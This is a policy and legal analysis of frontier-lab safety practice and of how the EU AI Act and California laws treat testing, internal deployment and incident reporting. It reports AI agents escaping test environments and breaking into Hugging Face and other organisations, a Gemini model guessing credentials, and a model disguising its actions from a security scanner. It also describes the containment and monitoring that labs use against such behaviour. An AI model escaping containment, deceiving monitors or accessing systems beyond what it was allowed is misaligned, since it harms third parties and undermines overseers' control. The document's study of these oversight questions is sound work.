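In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company uses from training to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The November account starts from where the model is running and who can use it, whereas the 2025 framework starts from how dangerous the model is.

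| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious use |

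OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A model in training has not been through all the safety training and reviews that come before release. Research can also involve much larger systems than a normal customer would run, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. During training, agents also take huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

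The company tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the work automatically. OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into their program. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop too. This is sensible, because otherwise a model or a fault that disabled Control Room would also remove the protection.

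Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can detect its bad behaviour, which is easier if the model writes down its intention to cheat. Some of the tests replay records of earlier work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The company treats giving staff this access as a major increase in risk because the model's mistakes can then directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. The staff version has the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public version. OpenAI had switched such protections off when Sol and the research model attacked Hugging Face, but that was during a test in the research stage, where isolation is meant to be the main safeguard.

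External deployment exposes a model to more people who may try to make it do harm. OpenAI therefore runs more tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews alerts from internal use, so weeks or months of staff use can reveal problems before release. After release, investigators can combine information from several accounts, which helps them catch a user who spreads an attack over many harmless-looking requests.

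This is the clearest account from any company discussed here of what it does at each stage, and it covers training far better than the 2025 framework does. But it describes current practice, which OpenAI could change without amending the framework. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage but is not required to do so every time.

### The framework OpenAI has not yet replaced

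OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted that most of the existing framework dates to 2023, when the levels it describes were still hypothetical.

The most ambitious proposal since then came on 28 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model had reached Critical. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and offered only initial guidelines. It said it was working on a framework that would turn the practices into rules.

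That framework does not seem to have appeared by early December. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include one on detecting misaligned behaviour and one on Control Room, but no new framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the High and Critical levels. The practice has therefore changed before the policy, and the stricter rules for training appear mainly in blog posts.

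The old levels fit some new risks poorly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model is High for AI self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity. At High, the framework's main requirement applies before deployment. But a model that speeds up AI research is likely to do so first inside the lab that built it, perhaps long before any customer gets it. The requirement would come too late unless OpenAI counts internal use as deployment, and a new framework ought to settle whether it does.

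### Anthropic's retreat from the pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the safeguards for the next level. The commitment covered training as well as release, and it did not depend on what rivals did.

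Anthropic had issued eight versions of its safety policy by the end of May 2026. With the second major version, in October 2024, it listed its lapses under the first. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but a company usually cannot double a deadline it has missed if someone else set it.

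In May 2025 Anthropic made a smaller change, which narrowed the policy's requirements for preventing theft. The policy's third level, ASL-3, required stronger security, and had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats Anthropic had to defend against. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Perhaps no company could have stopped such insiders, and Anthropic had originally promised too much. But when a company narrows a requirement just before it takes effect, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or avoiding an obligation.

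By early 2026, Anthropic was also having trouble applying its thresholds. One was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain the main risks from misaligned goals and how it had reduced them. On 10 February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous Opus.

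Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, arguing that the world would be less safe if one lab stopped while its rivals raced ahead. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy.

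The new policy took effect on the day that Anthropic's staff first got Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic started using a model with exceptional hacking ability under a policy that no longer obliged it to stop if its safeguards fell behind. The timing does not show that the model prompted the change, since a complete rewrite of the policy probably took months.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmaps set goals for safety work, and in April it reported meeting two of them, including the launch of some ambitious research projects. Its Risk Reports estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. Unlike a system card, which describes one model at about the time of its launch, these regular reports can take account of what the company has learned since. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, refined how Anthropic updates its assessment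 between reports when an individual model changes the risk, and revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Risk Reports do not replace a rule for training, however. A report on deployed models covers a new model only once someone is using it, and a finding of high risk does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. The reports may still reduce risk indirectly, since a company that must publish an embarrassing estimate has a reason to lower the risk first.

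Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is a serious one. If the most careful developer stops for a year, less careful ones may take its customers, staff and influence over industry practice, and the dangerous model will arrive anyway. But almost any costly pause would give rivals an advantage, so by this reasoning the promise to pause would lapse in nearly all the cases it was written for. The argument is also weaker against short pauses. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer and still released Astra in early September.

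In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, given that Anthropic had disclosed a few weeks earlier that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, though mostly because the test environment was badly configured. If Anthropic is confident that it will not need to pause, it should give up little by promising to do so in an emergency.

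A joint pause would keep one company from falling behind. The leading developers have signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

### Who can hold a company to its policy?

Unless a law says otherwise, a safety policy doesn't bind a lab the way a contract would, because the lab can change it alone and nobody can go to court to enforce it. OpenAI's management can overrule its advisers, and Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in about three months of 2026. Anthropic does keep a public list of its revisions and explain many of them, so outsiders can see what it has given up.

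Both companies have added some checks. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the policy under rules that protect them from retaliation. OpenAI's employees can propose any safety incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. In November, OpenAI invited four research organisations to examine its safeguards from the inside. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These arrangements make it more likely that someone will notice and report a breach, but each company still decides whether to stop its own training runs.

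Laws are beginning to attach consequences to published policies, but OpenAI's strictest rule, which covers Critical models in development, is not in the policy it wrote for regulators. OpenAI published that policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the law in California and the EU. It covers models that outsiders use and, in some cases, models that only staff use. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices beyond what the law requires. Because the rule on Critical models is in the Preparedness Framework, it may be one of the hardest for a regulator to enforce, even though it concerns the most dangerous models.

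A policy can influence a company even if nobody can enforce it. In August 2026, OpenAI largely followed the plan it had written in advance for a Critical model, at considerable expense and before it was certain the model was Critical. The framework gave staff who wanted to slow down something written to point to. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because the Hugging Face incident had also put the company under intense pressure from the press and governments. A fairer test would be whether the company follows its policy when that pressure is absent and a rival is about to launch a better model.

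Outsiders can also check promises about release much more easily than promises about training. They know when a model goes on sale and can see whether a system card came with it, which is how journalists caught Google in 2025. They cannot see a training run start, and they know about the escape of 20 September because OpenAI's own monitors found it and the company reported it. A company could therefore break a promise about training with much less risk of anyone finding out, even if its promise about release had identical wording.

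## Does the EU's research exemption cover a lab's testing?

The European Union's AI Act works largely as a product law and exempts most of the research that comes before a product. The exemption probably covers tests of a model that the developer never uses or releases, but probably not tests of one it already sells. Lawyers disagree about cases in between, such as a model that only the developer's staff use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may soon have to take a position, because it is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

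The EU published the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Much of the argument about research depends on the difference between AI models and AI systems, which have separate rules under the Act. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, is a trained network that can do many kinds of task. A system, such as ChatGPT, is the working software around a model.

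### Two exemptions and when they end

Article 2(6) exempts, with no time limit, a system or model that its developer built "specifically" for scientific research and that has this as its "sole purpose" when it enters service. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This second exemption applies whatever the developer's purpose, so a company can rely on it while building a commercial product.

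Under Article 3, placing a system or general-purpose model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. The developer must supply it "in the course of a commercial activity" but need not charge for it, so a free chatbot would still count even if its developer called it a research preview. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a restricted stage like Anthropic's Project Glasswing probably counts if any partner uses the model in the EU.

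"Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, for its intended purpose, either to whoever will use it or for the provider's "own use in the Union". The definition refers only to systems, not models.

Under the exemption in Article 2(8), researchers must still obey other EU law, and testing in real-world conditions is not covered. The second limit does not fit very well when an agent gets out of a simulation by accident and attacks a real company. Article 3 defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A company that tries a hiring tool on real applicants is doing this, but a company whose agent escapes by accident did not set out to gather data in the real world.

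The Act's recitals explain its articles but are not binding by themselves. Recital 25 confirms that research aimed at a product is exempt before release or first use, and that the Act applies in full to any resulting system that reaches the market.

Nobody has settled exactly which activities count as "research, testing or development". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the phrase could cover early experiments, pretraining and post-training, or only some of these. In April 2025, more than a year before any model was known to have escaped from a test, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) listed the limits of the research exemption among the Act's main uncertainties.

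### Scientific research and product research

Few frontier models could qualify for the scientific exemption. Pistillo, who wrote the memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads the words "specifically" and "sole" strictly, to mean that a developer must have built the model for science and must use it for nothing else. A general-purpose model that a lab trains to sell, and also lets its scientists use, would meet neither condition.

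The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop a product or improve a production process falls into a separate category, even if it is done in a small pilot plant. The comparison suggests that an AI project's size and purpose could help determine whether it counts as scientific research.

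Under this approach, scientific research would probably include work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it. It would probably also include a small model that OpenAI built with most of its weights set to zero to make its workings easier to follow, and Google DeepMind's simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies. Product research would include new methods for fixing weaknesses in current products or for using AI chips more efficiently.

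Pistillo admits that neither test works perfectly. Size alone cannot decide the matter, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and purely scientific. Purpose can change, since a lab may study a new way of learning out of curiosity and then build its next product on it. The EU's data-protection law also defines scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, and a company would prefer that definition. However, the contrast in Recital 25 between scientific and "product-oriented" research would mean very little if ordinary product development counted as science.

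In *The AI Act's Research Exemption*, the legal scholar Liane Colonna asks whether companies might use the exemption for regulatory arbitrage, here meaning describing commercial work as research to avoid the rules. The strict wording of Article 2(6) makes that fairly difficult for a large lab, which would have to show that a model had no commercial purpose at all. Article 2(8) is easier to exploit because a company doesn't need to claim a scientific purpose. It only has to keep testing and delay the point at which it counts as using or releasing the model. A lab that trains a very capable model, keeps it in "evaluation" for a year and uses what it learns in other products might never reach that point, at least by its own account.

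University researchers have fewer duties under the AI Act but are not free of rules. A group that trains a small model to study deception and runs it only on its own computers probably has no duties under the Act, but it must still follow data-protection law and recognised ethical standards. If the group uses a commercial AI system in its research, such as one that screens volunteers, the Act still covers that system under Recital 25. A trial on members of the public may count as real-world testing.

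Publishing the model makes the group's position less certain. Hacker and colleagues, cited by Pistillo, argue that the scientific exemption probably ends with a public release, because one rarely has science as its only purpose. The Act would then apply if the group had supplied the model as part of a commercial activity. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, a non-profit body can engage in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends. A single upload alongside a paper probably wouldn't count as commercial, but a maintained service with thousands of business users probably would.

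Recital 109 seems broader, since it exempts people who develop *or* use general-purpose models for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this goes too far, because a recital cannot override an article that requires both. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records that interested parties have asked the Commission how both exemptions should work in practice, including for pre-clinical research.

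### Does internal use count?

The Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment. Pistillo finds four phrases in Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, that might cover it.

| Who or what the Act covers | How this could include internal use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Providers that put AI systems into service | The definition includes the provider's own use in the Union | A lab could keep early systems away from its EU offices |
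| Providers that place AI systems on the market | Using a system in one's own business may be a commercial activity | This strains the ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between the two terms |
| Deployers located in the EU | Employees in an EU office may use a system that the company built elsewhere | Most duties fall on providers, not users |
| Systems abroad whose output people use in the EU | A system in the US may produce research that the company's EU staff then use | A regulator would struggle to trace the output |

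The first argument is the most convincing because it relies only on the definition of putting into service. It also fits Article 2(8) well, since testing is then exempt until the company starts using the system for real work. But these arguments are about systems, while the Act's main rules on severe risks apply to models. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A lab's coding agent could therefore be covered by the Act as a system and still create few duties for the lab, unless the lab used it for something on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring.

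A company could reasonably read the AI Act as imposing no duties on it for a general-purpose model that it uses only internally. Article 2(1) covers companies "placing on the market" such models and does not mention putting them into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Recital 97, a provider's duties begin once it places the model on the market.

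Pistillo answers with another part of Recital 97. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the provider should treat the model as being on the market. Staff usually use a model through software that gives it instructions, files and tools, and that software is a system. So if internal use puts the system into service, the model counts as being on the market, and the duties for models apply.

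The argument is neat, but it uses a recital to extend the article's wording, even though Pistillo refuses, a few pages away, to let Recital 109 widen an exemption. Pistillo could reply that Recital 97 fills a gap, while Recital 109 contradicts an article. Courts may accept this, since the EU's Court of Justice has used recitals to explain unclear rules, or they may decide that lawmakers deliberately left "putting into service" out of the phrase about models.

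Recital 97 also limits Pistillo's argument. Under it, the duties should not apply to a company's own model when it is used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This would exempt a model that summarises staff meetings, but probably not one that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot. AI research is harder to classify, because a model that helps design next year's product is not obviously essential to anything the company sells today.

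Pistillo's last argument is that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models in them, it would regulate a lab's weaker internal tools and leave the strongest unregulated. This is a good reason to prefer the broader reading where the text is unclear, and perhaps a better reason to amend it. For now the broader reading is plausible but untested, and a lab could still weaken it by keeping a model out of the EU.

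### Duties that reach back into development

The Commission says some duties start long before release. It told Tech Policy Press that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It takes the same position in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which treat later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. Yet the Commission's questions and answers on the Act, *Scope and objectives*, list research, development and prototyping before release among the exemptions.

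The duty to notify the Commission can also apply before a model is released. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under Article 52, a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. Labs plan their computing long in advance, so they often know before training starts, and the Commission can hear of a model months before the public does.

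The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the Act, goes further. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, explicitly including development before release, and to continue developing the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, although labs may use such models mostly internally.

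These duties can be reconciled with the exemption. Pistillo distinguishes between whether the Act covers a model and how far back the duties go once it does. If a company releases a model, the Commission can ask what it did about risks during training. If the company never uses or releases the model, the duties may never apply. The Act's definition of a provider supports this reading, because it describes someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market.

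Under this reading, a lab's duty to assess a risk before release may, oddly, depend on whether it later releases the model. Suppose a lab starts training a model in January, plans to release it in September, and discovers in June that the model has attacked another company. If the lab releases the model in September, the Commission could examine whether the lab had properly assessed the risk in June. But if the lab cancels the release because of the attack, the duty to have assessed that risk may disappear, even though the attack was the same. A lab that has just had a serious accident would therefore have a legal reason to reclassify the model as research.

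In July 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, stated the Commission's position that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). This is hard to dispute, but it offers little help with models that will never be placed on that market.

### Applying the rules to the summer's break-ins

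The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that the break-in at Hugging Face involved both a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased one.

The Commission has a fairly good case on Sol, assuming that OpenAI sold it in the EU. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and the tests of Sol came after. OpenAI could object that it was testing a different system, without the classifiers and standing instructions that customers get, and that nobody had put that system into service. But the systemic-risk duties apply to the model, and removing these safeguards does not create a new one. The guidelines' view of a single lifecycle supports this reading. The Commission could reasonably ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment for Sol considered what might happen when its own staff ran the model without the safeguards.

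The research model that did most of the damage is a much harder case, because OpenAI never planned to release it. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters, who works on digital policy at the European think tank cep, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. His reasons are that Article 2(8) exempts tests before release and that the reporting duty applies to models on the market. The scientific exemption would probably not help OpenAI, since a model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents looks like a step towards future products. But OpenAI does not need that exemption if Article 2(8) applies.

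There are two ways around Article 2(8), and both have problems. A few OpenAI employees used the research model, so Pistillo's argument about internal use might apply, but only if someone used the model in the EU for real work beyond testing it. Alternatively, the Commission could argue that a test no longer counts as testing once the model escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relates that a Commission official made this argument anonymously to Euronews. The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

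Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service. Scannell seems to be right on the wording alone. Putting into service requires someone to supply a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend the model to attack Hugging Face. A system can also affect the EU market without being placed on it. The comparison with a virus slightly supports Scannell's reading too, because the EU has separate rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms rather than relying on the law for finished medicines.

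Still, the official's position is sensible as policy. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and they are no safer because the agent that broke in was never for sale. Lawmakers presumably exempted testing because they expected it to stay inside the lab. A court that gave weight to the Act's purpose might decide that the exemption doesn't cover testing that reaches outside the lab, though it would have to read the text loosely to do so.

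Anthropic's three incidents also involved both kinds of model, two commercial and one for research, but these models had internet access by mistake and did not escape in the way the official described. For the two commercial models, the date of each run matters, because only a run before release would count as testing before the model reached the market. Product laws often draw lines of this kind, although it would be strange for liability to depend on the date, since the three organisations were equally exposed either way. For the research model, Anthropic could use the same defence as OpenAI.

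According to Soares, Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September, in which a Gemini model accessed three real companies' systems during a security test after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. By autumn, three of the leading developers had caused this type of incident, so the Act's treatment of tests mattered for more than one company.

### The Commission's inquiry

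The AI Office gained its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

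By 21 September the Commission had sent AI providers its first formal requests for information. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Act's panel of independent scientists that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). According to Soares, the other two were independent testing and monitoring after release.

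Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, which companies must now answer. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes Virkkunen as saying that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. The Act also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers, so a company that relies on the exemption still has to be careful about what it tells the Commission.

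Outside experts disagree about how far the other powers go. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, told Tech Policy Press that the legal powers exist and that the AI Office mainly needs political support, resources and expertise. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation. Benifei may be right about models on sale, but the Commission cannot use some of the powers he listed, such as recalling a model from the market, on a research model that was never sold.

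Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can also say it has shut a model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested checking whether the companies had kept their promises under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting security breaches. Regulators could also clarify which measures they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company had fixed the problem. Using the Code looks more promising than arguing about when an escaped agent enters service, because the Code explicitly covers development before release. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission would still have to base any fine on a duty in the Act itself.

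In a lesser-known incident in May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the programming language Ruby. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. If so, the Commission believes that at least some accidents during testing must be reported, which conflicts with Küsters' reading unless the models were already on the market.

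The seriousness of an incident matters too. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of code and credentials may not always meet that standard, though the Code of Practice also covers serious security breaches.

Without a clear duty to report incidents, the public depends on companies to disclose them voluntarily. The Commission's scientific panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. Küsters proposes that the Commission explain how companies should report serious incidents during tests, through the Code, new guidance or a separate system. Aviation offers a precedent, since independent investigators examine crashes on test flights as well as commercial ones and so would not need to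 decide whether an aircraft was already a product.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is a better argument than the comparison with a virus, at least for models on sale, because the Commission would not have to show that an escaped agent had entered service. It could argue that the company had a duty to assess the risks of its commercial model, including the risk of running it without safeguards near a weak barrier.

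The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August, when its power to fine began. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organisations happened before that date, though the duties were already in force. According to EUbusiness, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Sol and the Claude models are newer and have no such grace period. The Commission could reply that some failures continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected or a report that OpenAI still had not filed.

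The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the Act. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer could matter a great deal for the research models, because the Commission's public argument for enforcing the Act against an escaped test model depends on harm to the EU market.

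## When do laws outside the EU start to apply?

Outside the EU, developers usually have to start telling the public about a model's risks when they release it. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. A California bill would have imposed duties before training began, but it failed in 2024. China's rules on generative AI do not cover models that the public cannot use, and Britain relies on voluntary testing.

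### SB 1047: duties before training

California's lawmakers passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill, officially the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It had two triggers that would have made requirements apply before a model's release, and no American law since has kept either in full.

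The first requirements applied "before beginning to initially train" a covered model. By then the developer needed security against theft and misuse, a way to promptly shut everything down (including the training run itself), and a written safety protocol with senior staff responsible for it. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from an event such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

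The second trigger was any use of the model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it. Before such use, or before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, add safeguards, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use the model this way or release it. Because of the word "exclusively", use that was only partly for evaluation would still have counted. For example, Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview for their own work in February 2026. They also learned a great deal about its faults, but under SB 1047 the work alone would have made the assessment due that day.

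The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in were purely evaluation, so the second trigger would not have applied. The duties before training would have applied if the models were large and expensive enough to qualify. Developers also had to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting in ways no user had requested or a critical failure of the developer's controls. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that met the definition, which is arguable, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state more than a month before the break-in.

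### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group to develop a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed the bill that followed, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on duties at deployment.

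The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying" or for combining with other software. Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. Before or at deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved.

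A free "research preview" for the public counts as deployment because the definition doesn't mention payment or what the developer calls the launch. Giving invited testers access usually doesn't count. Anthropic's Project Glasswing falls between these cases. Its partners used the model to search for flaws in their own software, which looks like ordinary use, and many of them had it for weeks before Anthropic published the system card. Whether the report was due earlier depends on whether the main purpose of that early access was to evaluate the model or to repair the partners' software, and outsiders can't easily tell.

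SB 53 applies only to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations", or single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for a typical language model is that the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just under the threshold. But the law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a further 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of reinforcement learning would put the same model above the threshold.

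The threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The main advantage of using computing power is that developers can calculate in advance whether they will cross the threshold. However, it is only a rough measure of danger. A company that finds a more efficient way to train could build a very dangerous model below the threshold and have no obligations under California's SB 53. Lawmakers foresaw some of this, and from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

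Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In this limited sense, the law applies from the start of training. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computing, so it is unclear whether a half-finished model already counts.

Most of the duties that apply before release fall only on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, the risks from internal use, and how the company reviews those risks when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

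They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, and they are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, so a quarterly summary could easily have reached the state after the public knew about the model.

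The revenue test can exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains enormous models but sells nothing, because it might have no revenue. Unless such a laboratory belongs to a larger group, it has no duty to publish a framework or report on internal use, however capable its models are. The test uses money to separate research from product, but applies this to the company instead of the model. It therefore exempts the kind of developer that outsiders know least about.

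Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, the deadline is 24 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

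OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition. The break-in caused no known injuries, and it is not clear that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than escaped its notice. The long-running model that disguised its actions from a security scanner during internal use comes closer to meeting the definition. That was deception during real work, but it would be hard to argue that it brought a catastrophe materially closer. SB 1047 would have covered more such cases because it could have required developers to report a serious failure of controls even if no one had been hurt.

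SB 53 gives companies' own policies some legal force. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its published framework, fails to report or publishes a misleading statement. That maximum is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

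### New York's RAISE Act

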